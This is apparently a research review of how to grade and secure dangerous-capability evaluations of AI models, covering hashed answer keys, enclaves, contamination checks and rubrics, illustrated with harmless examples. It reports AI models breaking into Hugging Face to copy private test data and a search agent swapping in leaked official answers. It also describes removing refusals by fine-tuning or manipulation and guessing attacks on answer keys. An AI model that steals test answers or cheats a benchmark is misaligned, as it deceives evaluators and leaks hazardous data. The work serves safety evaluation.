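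The evidence differs most from the intended use in the kind of answer graded. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer, and the reference answers that Zheng and colleagues used averaged about 25 tokens. The evidence is therefore good for short hazardous questions with one answer, such as the name of a reagent or a temperature, but weak for the explanations of several hundred words that evaluators often want to grade.

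### Several correct answers

Suppose the question asks for a compound that keeps a cell culture near pH 7.4, and the reference answer is "phosphate". A model that answers "HEPES", another standard buffer, is right, but the matcher should reject its answer because the matcher's task is only to check whether the answer matches the reference. This error makes the model look less capable than it is, and it is most likely to affect an unusually able model, which may give a method that whoever wrote the key never considered.

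Listing every acceptable answer is feasible for buffers but not for a question like "Write a DNA sequence that encodes this protein." Even a chain of three amino acids (methionine, glycine and serine) has 24 correct sequences, because several DNA triplets can encode the same amino acid, and an ordinary protein has more than anyone could list. A short program can instead translate any proposed sequence and check that it produces the right protein. Chandak and colleagues accept that for some tasks checking an answer is easier than matching it to a reference.

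RAND, an American research organization, faced this problem when it tested whether models could choose suitable software for biological design. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven leading models the same 61 questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model picked one program from a list of 53 and earned the point if the researchers had marked that program as suitable. In the open format, the model had to name a program itself. The researchers accepted the same programs as before, plus any others that biology experts, after reviewing the literature, judged suitable and specific enough.

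On the 32 questions about what a program does, six of the seven models scored above 80% in multiple choice, and all seven did slightly worse in the open format. On the other 29, which described a design problem, multiple-choice scores were again generally higher. The format may matter more than the small gap suggests, because the two formats also had different answer keys. Seeing the listed programs presumably raised the multiple-choice scores, while the wider range of accepted answers raised the open ones, so the two effects would partly cancel. Grading the open answers again, against the listed programs alone, would separate them.

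RAND published its prompts with the biological tasks left blank, but withheld the questions and the full list of programs. Outsiders can see what kind of answer earned credit but can't check whether the experts were right to accept a particular program.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, propose a way to automate the experts' part. They found that exact text comparison rejected 42% of correct answers. Their grader accepts any answer that matches the reference and looks up evidence on the question before judging the rest. Averaged over correct and incorrect answers, its error rate was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best of eight traditional graders. For hazardous questions, this partly defeats the purpose of a private answer key, because the grader would have to search for the dangerous answer. That would expose the question to whoever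 runs the search engine, unless the evaluators hold their own copy of the literature.

### Partly correct answers and long procedures

The reference answer to "Why does bread dough rise?" might be that yeast produces carbon dioxide and gluten traps it. A response that mentions only the gas fails under Chandak and colleagues' rule because it doesn't cover the whole reference. A matcher that gives partial credit might award it 0.5. Neither grade shows whether the omission matters, which depends on the flour. Someone using wheat flour can make bread without knowing about gluten, but someone using rice flour, which has none, needs to know that something must trap the gas.

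Partial credit also makes grades less dependable. Khatore and colleagues told models to give vague answers with several possibilities when unsure. When GPT-4.1 mini was both the answering model and the matcher, this raised the grade on 3.8% of GPQA-Diamond's conceptual questions under yes-or-no grading and on 34.9% under partial credit. The average grade didn't improve in either case. Padding an answer, or following the correct answer with a contradiction, generally lowered scores. These were simple tricks, and the researchers did not train any model to fool the matcher.

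Graders need a separate rule for responses that hedge between two answers. "Add 8 g or 80 g of salt" contains the right amount for a litre of phosphate-buffered saline, but a beginner couldn't tell which amount is right. Such answers count as wrong under the grading instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), and a human grader who followed the same instructions agreed with the model's grades on 98% of a sample of single-answer questions. A response can also contain the reference answer by accident. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of information retrieval, describes five responses in which a model reported finding nothing relevant and then gave general advice that included the answer.

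Long procedures are the hardest answers to compare. To make yoghurt, a cook heats milk to about 85 °C, cools it to about 43 °C, stirs in a spoonful of live yoghurt and keeps the mixture warm for several hours. A response that adds the live yoghurt before the milk cools has almost the same words and numbers as the reference, but the heat kills the bacteria, so the milk doesn't turn into yoghurt. A response that leaves out the heating to 85 °C still produces yoghurt, though it is usually thinner. A matcher that counts differences would treat the two responses alike.

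The longer the procedure, the more misleading partial credit becomes. If a procedure has $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and any error is fatal, then the average partial credit is $p$ but the chance that the whole procedure works is

$$p^n.$$

With 20 steps and $p = 0.95$, the average credit is 95% and the chance of success is 36%. This is only an illustration, since real errors are neither independent nor always fatal, but single mistakes do ruin otherwise competent work. In another part of the RAND study, models had to run a protein-analysis program and report a final number, and many attempts failed because of a single mistake. RAND could detect these failures because the number depended on all the earlier steps and a script compared it with the correct value. A written laboratory procedure produces no such number unless someone carries it out.

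Evaluators can partly solve the problem by replacing the procedure with short questions that each have one answer, such as "At what temperature should the live yoghurt go in?" A small matcher can grade the answers reliably. But the questions reveal the critical steps, so a model that answers them all correctly might not have mentioned those steps unprompted.

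## Keeping the answer key secret

Answer matching protects hazardous knowledge only while the answer key stays secret, and a leak can't be undone. Evaluators can either share the key with very few people or publish it in a form that lets others check an answer without seeing the correct one.

### Who holds the key and how it gets out

Whoever wrote the questions usually holds the answer key, such as a government institute, a developer or an outside evaluator. SecureBio, for example, ran its own biology benchmarks on GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released the model (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Sometimes there is no written key. For the same model, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try to draw out non-public information about biological threats and judge the results themselves, in a secure environment (OpenAI, quoted in Turner, *Biosecurity Evals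 in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). This leaves no key to steal, but it also means nobody else can repeat the grading.

Most keys do exist in writing, and graders need copies. If each of 20 holders has a 1% chance of leaking the key in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

A person or an AI model could also steal the answer key. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test searched for its answers, broke into the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An evaluator who gives a tampered model tools should therefore keep the key on a different machine from the model.

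Evaluators can also leak the answer key by using a commercial model as the judge. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that anyone who tests a model through its owner's servers shows the owner every question in plain text. A request to a judge usually contains the reference answer as well. The owner may promise not to log requests, but Trask and colleagues warn that such arrangements can fail by accident and let test material into later training. A model trained on those logs could repeat the answers to its users. If the company also releases open-weight models, the key might end up in public weights.

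### Hashmarks

Bricman's proposal is to publish the key, but only after scrambling it. A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but there is no practical way to compute the text from the string. Websites store passwords like this, so that they can check a password without keeping a readable copy. Bricman calls a benchmark with hashed answers a hashmark, and several experts and an auditor build one together:

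1. Each expert writes questions with short answers, hashes each answer together with its question, and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they are confident about, hash those answers in the same way and return them.
3. The auditor discards every question that too few experts answered, and every question on which their hashes disagree.
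4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

If $H$ is the hash function, $Q$ a question and $a$ the experts' answer, the published hash is $h = H(Q, a)$. Anyone can then put the question to a model, take its answer $R$ and check whether

$$H(Q, R) = h.$$

Mixing the question into the hash, known as salting, forces an attacker to hash a dictionary of chemicals again for each question. Without salting, "carbon dioxide" would have the same hash wherever it was the answer, so an attacker could hash the dictionary once and look up every answer in the benchmark.

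The auditor never receives a readable answer, so someone who broke into its computers would find only hashes. The auditor also does not need to know the subject, because it relies on agreement between experts instead of checking the content. If the experts agree on a wrong answer, the auditor cannot detect the mistake.

The drawback of hashing is that answers must match to the last character. "Carbon dioxide", "carbon dioxide" and "CO2" mean the same thing but have three unrelated hashes. If two experts write the same correct answer differently, the question is dropped, and a model that gives the right answer in a different form may get no credit. Bricman suggests asking for a chemical's standard name or its SMILES string, which writes a molecule as a line of text. SMILES strings need a further rule, since "CCO" and "OCC" are both valid for ethanol.

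Hashmarks can't grade free-form answers directly, because two wordings of the same explanation have different hashes. The four correct recipes for phosphate-buffered saline in the first section would also have four different hashes. An evaluator could have a second model reduce a long answer to a single term and hash that, but the hashmark would then be about as informative as the short questions that answer matching handles best.

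### Guessing the hashed answers

Although nobody can reverse a hash, anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. They could find the answer to a yes-or-no question within two guesses. Bricman therefore uses a deliberately slow hash function, set so that each guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor.

If the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals, trying them all takes 10,000 minutes (just under seven days) on one core, or ten minutes on a thousand. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists a price of 19 cents an hour for a machine with four cores, so the search would cost about $8. The salt forces an attacker to run a separate search for each question, but finding the answers to 200 such questions would still cost only about $1,600.

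A slower hash would cost both attackers and evaluators more. At one minute per hash, the 360,000 answers in the first section's example would already need up to 6,000 core-hours. If each hash took an hour, an attacker would pay about $475 for one question, and the evaluator would pay about $17,000 for the whole test.

The number of plausible answers matters much more. A temperature in whole degrees between 0 and 200 °C takes at most 201 guesses, a little over three hours on one core, so most of the numbers in a laboratory protocol are unsuitable as secret answers. A sequence of 20 DNA letters has $4^{20}$ possible spellings, about 1.1 trillion, which would take one core two million years to try. But the number of plausible answers depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker knows that the sequence comes from a particular gene of 1,500 letters, there are only 1,481 possibilities,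 and trying them all takes a day.

This is why Bricman wants answers that are obscure as well as unambiguous. The two requirements are in tension because the protocol keeps a question only if several experts independently give the same answer, and fewer experts will know a more obscure answer.

Language models make the guessing easier. If a tampered model's first answer to a question is usually wrong but its 100 most likely answers include the right one, an attacker can hash all 100 in 100 minutes on one core, for less than ten cents. The attacker also learns from the matching hash which guess was right, as they would from published grades.

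Bricman acknowledges that this confirmation has some value to bad actors, but argues that a hashmark only has to be expensive enough that they prefer other ways to get the knowledge. This argument is weak when a search costs a few dollars. Bricman also argues that a model that can rank the right answer highly already has some of the knowledge. That is true, but the person using the model may have had no idea which of the hundred answers to believe. The protection also shrinks as models improve, since a better model needs fewer guesses.

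The scheme does help against people who want to train a dangerous model and not just read the key. A hashed answer is either right or wrong, so there is no partial credit to guide the training, and each check takes a minute.

The questions remain readable, so a hashmark is still an attention hazard. To reduce this hazard, Bricman considers adding many less sensitive questions as decoys. But if only 10% of the questions are truly dangerous, a model could score 90% while missing all of them, or score 10% by answering only those. Bricman also suggests releasing the questions in stages, with the correct answers to one stage serving as the password to the next. An evaluator whose model failed the first stage would never see the rest.

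### Hosted scoring and encrypted release

Another option is to publish the questions and have an organization keep the answer key on its own server. Developers submit their models' answers and receive a total score. This works for free-form answers because the server can store reference answers of any length and grade with a matcher. It also leaves outsiders no hashes to attack.

The total can still give the key away. Suppose a developer submits answers to a 200-question quiz on baking and scores 120, then changes the answer to question 37 and submits again. If the total falls to 119, the old answer was right. If it rises to 121, the new one is. If it stays at 120, both are wrong, or the server accepts both. In general, for two answer sheets $A$ and $A'$ that differ on one question only,

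$$S(A') - S(A) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{only the old answer is correct} \\ +1 & \text{only the new answer is correct} \\ \phantom{+}0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Bricman describes this attack as an obstacle to any scheme that reveals only how many answers are right. An attacker can also test many guesses together, because a total of zero rules out every guess on the sheet. Rounding the score to the nearest ten only slows the attack. The attacker can adjust the sheet until the total is on the boundary between two rounded values, where changing a single answer can change the rounded score. The best defence is a strict limit on submissions and a check that one person isn't submitting under several names.

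With open-weight models, a better option is for developers to send the host the tampered model itself, so the host can ask the questions in private. An attacker would then have to know a question before testing a guess at its answer.

A third approach, encrypted release, is to put the whole answer key online in encrypted form and give the password to approved graders. They can read the reference answers in full and run their own matcher without a server. Encryption also keeps the text away from search engines and programs that collect training data. But unlike hashing, encryption is reversible, so a single leaked password exposes every answer. Changing the password afterwards would not help, because people may already have downloaded the old file. Encrypted release is therefore best suited to delivering the answer key to people who could have been trusted with it anyway.

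### Secure hardware

Each of these arrangements requires trust. Hosted scoring depends on the host's honesty, and a hashmark does not stop a developer from lying about the result. Since about 2024, several groups have tried to reduce the trust needed by running evaluations inside secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer that even its operator cannot look into.

The seal depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key. It also hashes all the software it has loaded and signs the hash, a step called attestation. The model's owner and the evaluator send in the model and the questions only after each has checked that the signed hash matches the software they agreed on. They encrypt both so that only this enclave can open them. The enclave then runs the test and releases the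 agreed result.

Trask and colleagues used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered chemical, biological and cyber hazards, among others, and no model had processed them before. The enclave let the evaluators run the test without Google handing over the model or seeing the questions. Staff at AVERI, an evaluation organization, decrypted the model's answers and graded them themselves.

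The protection had gaps. AVERI could not inspect all of the code because Google could not run the model with open-source components alone. Google also signed and verified the attestation. The guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not colluding against the user, but here the same company owned both the cloud provider and the model from which the questions were meant to be kept secret.

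Trask and colleagues note that evaluators of open-weight models don't need an enclave to hide their questions from the model's owner. But enclaves could help these evaluators with two other problems.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a commercial Microsoft service that runs a language model inside an enclave and lets customers verify which model, software and standing instructions it uses. In principle, an evaluator could use such a model as a judge and send it the reference answers without Microsoft being able to read them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies the same idea to two parties who each have a private text, with a model in a protected environment working on both. Unlike a hashmark, this doesn't require the texts to match exactly. That paper's experiments used public reading and question-answering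 datasets.

Outsiders also need a way to check a score without seeing the answer key. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, the enclave publishes a signed statement that links the score to hashes of the model and the test. Outsiders can use it to confirm that the evaluator did not swap the model or change the key afterwards, but not that the answers in the key are correct.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors, because the enclaves they used did not support graphics chips.

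| | Inside the enclave | Same processor type, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| General knowledge score (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The loss of accuracy comes mainly from compressing the model. This matters for a safety test because a compressed model may look less dangerous than the one attackers would use. Newer hardware removes most of these drawbacks. Trask and colleagues used an enclave that includes an Nvidia H100 graphics chip and reported a computing overhead of under 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

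The remaining problems are mostly physical security and scale. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the cloud provider still has to protect the machines from people with physical access. The largest models need many chips at once, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from only one of them may not give an auditor enough information. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that sceptics can choose which result to believe. They recognize that this is a bad trade for a hazardous key, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the data.

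### Finding out whether a test has leaked

A leaked key also spoils the test, because a model may have seen the answers. This problem, called contamination, is common among public benchmarks. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

A model with a search tool can find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues gave three search agents from the company Perplexity the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with answers on Hugging Face. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and used that instead. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

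Restricting access to a dataset did not prevent public copies from appearing, since anyone with permission to download it can upload one. Han and colleagues detected copies by comparing the pages that the agents retrieved with the text of the test, which misses paraphrases. When they limited searches to pages from before the test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell. This suggests that later pages had helped, although the date filter relied on information that some pages lack. Evaluators can't safely search the web for copies of a hazardous test, but they can check the pages that a model has already retrieved.

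Contamination from training is harder to detect. One precaution is a canary string, a long random sequence that the authors put in every file of a test. Developers can remove any document that contains it from their training data, and evaluators can give a model the first half and ask for the rest. Guessing 32 random hexadecimal digits is practically impossible, so a model that completes the string was almost certainly trained on it. But a model that fails may still have been trained on a copy of the questions with the string removed. If the authors put a different string in each grader's copy, they may also learn whose copy leaked.

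A more direct test is to compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on equally difficult ones written after its training ended. If it does much better on the old ones, it has probably seen them. This works only if someone keeps questions in reserve, so developers have begun to publish only part of their tests. According to *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, OpenAI is publishing ten questions from that genetics test and giving 50 to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. OpenAI generates the data behind each problem, so it knows the right answer without taking it from a publication.

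Bio-Probe, an exploratory OpenAI test that Turner describes, gets its answers from unpublished experiments. Seven academics supplied 21 private results from work they did in 2025 or 2026. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It can't have memorized the outcome or find it online if the academics have told nobody else.

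The answers stay secret only until the academics publish them. The method is also hard to extend to the most hazardous questions, because someone would have to run dangerous experiments to get the answers, which would create the knowledge that the secrecy is meant to contain.

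## Rubrics and how much of the answer they reveal

Answer matching works best when the reference answer is a single short fact. To grade an explanation or a procedure of several hundred words, evaluators usually write a rubric and have an expert or a model judge apply it. A specific rubric can reveal as much as an answer key, as the buffer example in the first section showed. An abstracted rubric describes the qualities of a good answer without stating its correct content, so evaluators could safely publish it, but the judge must supply the knowledge it leaves out.

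### One recipe under four rubrics

The yoghurt recipe from the section on reference answers shows the range. The most revealing rubric is a full item list, which amounts to the recipe itself:

1. Heats the milk to 80–90 °C.
2. Has the milk at 40–45 °C when the bacteria go in.
3. Uses live yoghurt as the source of bacteria.
4. Keeps the mixture at 40–45 °C for 4 to 12 hours.

A keyword list contains only technical terms and numbers, such as "85 °C", "43 °C", "live yoghurt" and "six hours". It gives away the ingredients and temperatures but not how they fit together. General criteria applied to each subgoal reveal less. The rubric names a few stages, such as preparing the milk and adding the bacteria, and the judge decides whether the conditions at each stage are suitable. A scale of quality alone reveals nothing about yoghurt, because the same scale could be used to grade unrelated procedures.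 It might run from 1 (critical steps are missing or wrong) to 4 (the procedure would work as written).

Suppose one model tells the cook to heat milk to 85 °C, stir in live yoghurt, let the mixture cool to 43 °C and keep it there for six hours. This fails because the hot milk kills the bacteria. Another model tells the cook to warm long-life milk to 43 °C, add a dried starter culture and keep it there for six hours. This works because the manufacturer has already heated the milk. The two answers might score as follows, out of 4.

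| Way of scoring | Live yoghurt added at 85 °C (fails) | Long-life milk and dried starter (works) |
|---|---|---|
| Item list, each item counted separately | 3 | 2 |
| Item list, no points after a missed step | 1 | 0 |
| Keyword list | 4 | 2 |
| Quality scale, judge who knows that heat kills the bacteria | 1 | 4 |
| Quality scale, judge who doesn't know | 4 | 4 |

Only the knowledgeable judge with the abstracted scale grades both answers correctly. The item list helps a judge who knows nothing about yoghurt spot the early addition, but it also leads that judge to mark down the good answer, because whoever wrote the list didn't think of long-life milk. Without a list, the same judge can't tell the answers apart, since both are fluent and detailed.

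### Full item lists: the Gryphon rubrics

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an earlier study of people, for which Gryphon Scientific built rubrics of this kind. Gryphon also helped write the gpt-oss rubrics. In the study, fifty biologists with PhDs and fifty students all researched five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4.

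Gryphon's specialists broke exemplary answers to each task into detailed points, which graders used to score responses from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy measured whether the participant had included every key step, and completeness whether the answer contained the practical know-how that makes those steps work. Innovation gave credit for new approaches, including solutions missing from the accuracy and completeness lists. An expert with a PhD in virology scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them again with a model judge.

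The accuracy points didn't simply add up. A participant who missed a basic step got no credit for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, because the early failure would have prevented the later success. This reduces the distortion that partial credit causes in long procedures. In the earlier example of $n$ steps, each correct with probability $p$, the $k$-th point now requires all of the first $k$ steps to be right, so the average credit falls from $p$ to

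$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k.$$

With 20 steps and $p = 0.95$, that comes to 61%. This still overstates the 36% chance of success, but by much less than ordinary partial credit does.

The innovation score was meant to catch answers like the one with long-life milk. A rubric can't list unanticipated solutions, so graders had to rely more on their own expertise for this score, even though they had the most detailed kind of rubric. Scores were low throughout, and OpenAI thinks this may be because participants chose well-known techniques.

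With GPT-4, the average completeness score rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though neither increase was statistically significant. Answers written with GPT-4 also tended to be longer, so OpenAI could not tell whether the participants who used it had found more information or only written more of it down.

OpenAI withheld the rubrics as an information hazard. According to its gpt-oss model card, the company adjusted both the gpt-oss rubric and the model judge in response to feedback from the expert who checked the judge's grades. That presumably improved the grades, but it also means the expert's agreement with the judge is not an independent check.

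The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on these questions because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues report that after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the human expert baseline, but within the margin of error of three other open-weight models. The four models may have about equal knowledge, or the rubric may be so easy that it can't distinguish them. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the rubric.

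### Keyword lists written by models

Expert rubrics are slow to write, so some researchers have models write them. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, tested a keyword method that Sharma and others had devised, then developed an alternative. They needed to grade long answers to eight tasks about chemical weapons. The keyword method has four steps:

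1. A helpful-only model, meaning one that does not refuse harmful requests, writes many answers to the task. For the eight tasks this was a version of Claude 3.6 Sonnet.
2. A model picks out specific technical terms from each answer, such as temperatures and reagents, and groups terms that serve the same purpose.
3. The model merges the lists and keeps the groups that appear in most of the answers.
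4. A new answer earns one point for each group from which it contains at least one term.

The instructions exclude words that appear in the question, so a model can't earn points by restating it. They also exclude words that a model might use when refusing.

No expert has to write the keywords, but nobody checks that they are correct either. The method treats whatever a strong model often repeats as true, so a mistake that appears in most of its answers becomes worth a point. When the model is right, the list contains the reagents and numbers that evaluators want to keep secret. A keyword list therefore needs almost as much protection as a list written by experts, but is less trustworthy.

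Keywords also don't capture the order of steps. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that procedures with physically implausible sequences could score highly. Researchers at RAND had a related difficulty with their own automatic grader. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists clarity and the sequence of steps as problems that rubric designers still have to address. A keyword list also treats all errors alike. Missing the best temperature by a few degrees may reduce the yield slightly, while using the wrong solvent may destroy all of the product, but each error loses one point.

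### Comparing each subgoal with an anchor answer

Kaunismaa and colleagues instead use anchored comparison, in which a model judge compares the tested answer with an anchor, a fixed answer to the same question that doesn't have to be correct. Before grading, a model reads several anchors and lists three or four subgoals that most of them share. For yoghurt, these might be preparing the milk, adding the bacteria and keeping the mixture warm.

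The judge then reads the tested answer and one anchor, in random order, and lists at least four technical differences under each subgoal. For each difference, it first writes down relevant background knowledge, then compares the two answers and rates how much the difference matters. Its instructions could apply to any chemistry. It must treat all values within a reasonable range as equally good, check that the steps are in a workable order, and prefer an omission to a false statement.

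Finally, the judge gives each answer a score from 1 to 5 on every subgoal. If $t_{jk}$ is the tested answer's score on subgoal $k$ in the comparison with anchor $j$, $a_{jk}$ is the anchor's score, and $w_k$ is the weight of the subgoal, the final score with $m$ anchors is

$$S = 4 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k} w_k\,(t_{jk} - a_{jk}).$$

The weights sum to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 8, and a score of 4 means the tested answer is as good as the anchors.

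One weakness is that each subgoal's weight roughly reflects how much of the text it takes up. Suppose adding the bacteria takes up 20% of a yoghurt recipe. An answer that adds them to hot milk gets 1 for that subgoal, where the anchors get 5, and matches the anchors on everything else. Its score is 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.2, only slightly below the parity score of 4, even though the recipe can't work. A sensible judge might also lower the other subgoal scores, but the formula doesn't require it.

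The researchers chose ten anchors for each task from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They first selected the answers that contained the most keywords, then used those as anchors to select better anchors from a new batch of answers, so the keyword lists still had some influence on the choice of anchors. Good anchors matter because almost every answer would score close to 8 against poor ones.

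An error in an anchor does no harm if the judge detects it, but shared errors can distort the score in two ways. If the tested answer contains the same error as the anchor, the judge passes over it because it is instructed to ignore details on which the answers agree. If the judge shares the anchor's error, it will deduct points from an answer that gets the detail right. Kaunismaa and colleagues average over several anchors and several runs of the judge, which evens out random errors but not errors that all these models share.

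Evaluators could publish the general criteria without risk, and the subgoals are only headings. The anchors need protection because they are the highest-scoring of dozens of attempts at a hazardous question. But they are less dangerous than an answer key, since no expert has confirmed that they are right.

Needing a knowledgeable judge can undo some of this benefit. Kaunismaa and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model that they first had to manipulate so that it wouldn't refuse. Using a closed model as the judge means sending the anchors and the tested answers to its developer. A full item list might let evaluators use a weaker model on their own machine.

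### How the two methods performed

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested their grading in three ways, first against human judgment. Chemical weapons experts from Surge AI, a data company, read 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks and judged which answer in each pair would be more useful to a novice, and how strongly they preferred it. The study took about a week and cost $20,545.50, about $171 per pair. The researchers compared the experts' choices with those of both grading methods and with the crude rule of always picking the longer answer.

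| | Anchored comparison | Keyword rubric | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts' choices | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Rank correlation with strength of preference | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The keyword rubric was barely better than measuring length. Its lead of three percentage points is about four of the 120 pairs, and length better predicted how strongly the experts preferred an answer.

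The judge reached 88% by comparing the two answers in each pair directly, without anchors. The result supports the judge and its criteria, but it does not test anchoring or the shared errors described above. The researchers had revised the judge's instructions after hearing the experts' comments, though the original version had already reached 87% on the same pairs. Choosing the better of two answers is also easier than deciding whether either would work.

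The experts also read an earlier, longer version of the judge's written reasons and rated 72% of them better than "okay". According to Surge AI, the judge found most of the errors the experts found, but it occasionally made numerical mistakes and sometimes gave the benefit of the doubt to the answer it had already judged better.

#### Planted mistakes

For the second test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into strong answers by changing temperatures, swapping solvents or rearranging steps. The mistakes varied in how obvious they were, and the most obvious kind might change 100 °C to 250 °C. The researchers avoided the subtlest changes, such as 100 °C to 105 °C, because many weren't clearly errors. A mistake counted as caught if it lowered the answer's score.

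The keyword rubrics caught 10.5% of the mistakes. This low rate is expected because changing a detail that isn't on the keyword list doesn't affect the score. Anchored comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 50.9% of all mistakes and 72.6% of the most obvious ones. The next best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 34.3% of all mistakes by the same method. Both judges used the same abstracted criteria, so the difference came from each model's knowledge or ability to detect mistakes.

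A judge that misses about half of all mistakes is most likely to pass a flawed answer when the answer contains few of them. If the judge catches each fatal error with a probability of 51%, independently of the others, it will miss all the errors in an answer with three about 12% of the time, but it will miss a single error 49% of the time. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a tampered model's procedure would work, and evaluators who rely on it will tend to overestimate capable models that make few mistakes.

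#### Published procedures

The third test used harmless chemistry with known correct answers. The researchers collected articles from an organic synthesis journal that has experts vet its procedures. For each article, a model wrote a question that the article would ideally answer. The researchers then built keyword rubrics and anchors from models' answers to these questions, as they had for the hazardous tasks, and graded each article as if a model had written it.

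| Source of the answer | Keywords found | Anchored comparison (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Published article | 40.4% | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.1% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.6% | 0.8 |

The keyword rubric scored a vetted procedure no higher than an answer from Llama and far lower than one from Claude. Claude had an advantage because the keywords came from its answers and DeepSeek-R1's. A rubric made this way measures how closely an answer resembles those of the models that supplied the keywords. It would give a tampered model credit for repeating their mistakes and withhold credit if the tampered model used a better method.

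Anchored comparison put the three sources in the right order. The judge rated the article as more accurate than the anchors, even though the anchors were probably wrong in places. However, the published procedures averaged 4.6, not far above parity. The score shows whether an answer is better than the anchors, but no score marks the point where a procedure starts to work.

Kaunismaa and colleagues caution that this test probably exaggerates the faults of keyword rubrics. The journal's chemistry is research-level, and models are likely much worse at it than at the hazardous tasks. Keywords taken from strong models' answers should therefore be more accurate for the hazardous tasks.

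#### Length and repeatability

Longer answers scored better under both methods. They have more chances to include a keyword, and the judge in an anchored comparison tends to see them as more detailed. For Llama, each additional 1,000 characters raised the anchored score by at most 0.14 points. On the task where this effect was largest, Llama's answers averaged about 4,000 characters and Claude's about 8,000, so writing as much as Claude would have raised Llama's score by about 0.56 points. For comparison, the two models were 1.8 points apart on the harmless syntheses.

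Some of this may be deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. The experts preferred the longer answer in 72% of pairs, either for that reason or because length impresses people too. But fine-tuning can change how much a model writes, so a tampered model might appear to have gained knowledge when it has only become wordier. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore asked for answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded any that were more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter. They also had to control the length of the training examples, because fine-tuned models tended to write answers of that length whatever the prompt specified.

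Even when answer length doesn't change, the judge's scoring can vary between runs. When the researchers reran comparisons between Claude's and Llama's answers, 76% of the judge's points agreed with those from other runs. When both answers came from Claude, only 60% did. The judge is thus least consistent when two answers are close in quality, as they might be when an evaluator compares two versions of the same tampered model. Averaging scores over repeated comparisons helps, but it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

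### Scales that name no correct content

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders could assess answers using only scales of quality in *SciHazard*, a benchmark of dangerous questions in twelve disciplines. They used two four-level scales. Executability runs from an answer that lacks almost all critical steps to an essentially complete and feasible plan. Net-new risk runs from common knowledge to information that is extremely hard to find in public. The standard yoghurt recipe would get 4 for executability and 1 for net-new risk. A few facts from an obscure dairy journal, with no indication of how to use them, might get 1 for executability and 4 for net-new risk.

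Three PhD candidates in the relevant field independently graded the answers to 173 questions. They also gave each answer a single overall score for harmfulness. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ the disagreement they would expect by chance. Alpha is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It was 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk, but only 0.57 for overall harmfulness. The experts had apparently weighed the two aspects differently when they had to combine them in their heads.

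Abstracted scales can therefore produce consistent grades, but only with a lot of work by subject experts. Grading took an average of 1.47 hours per answer, and each of two rounds of review added 0.62 hours. Even if these figures cover all three experts together, grading and reviewing the 173 answers took about 470 hours.

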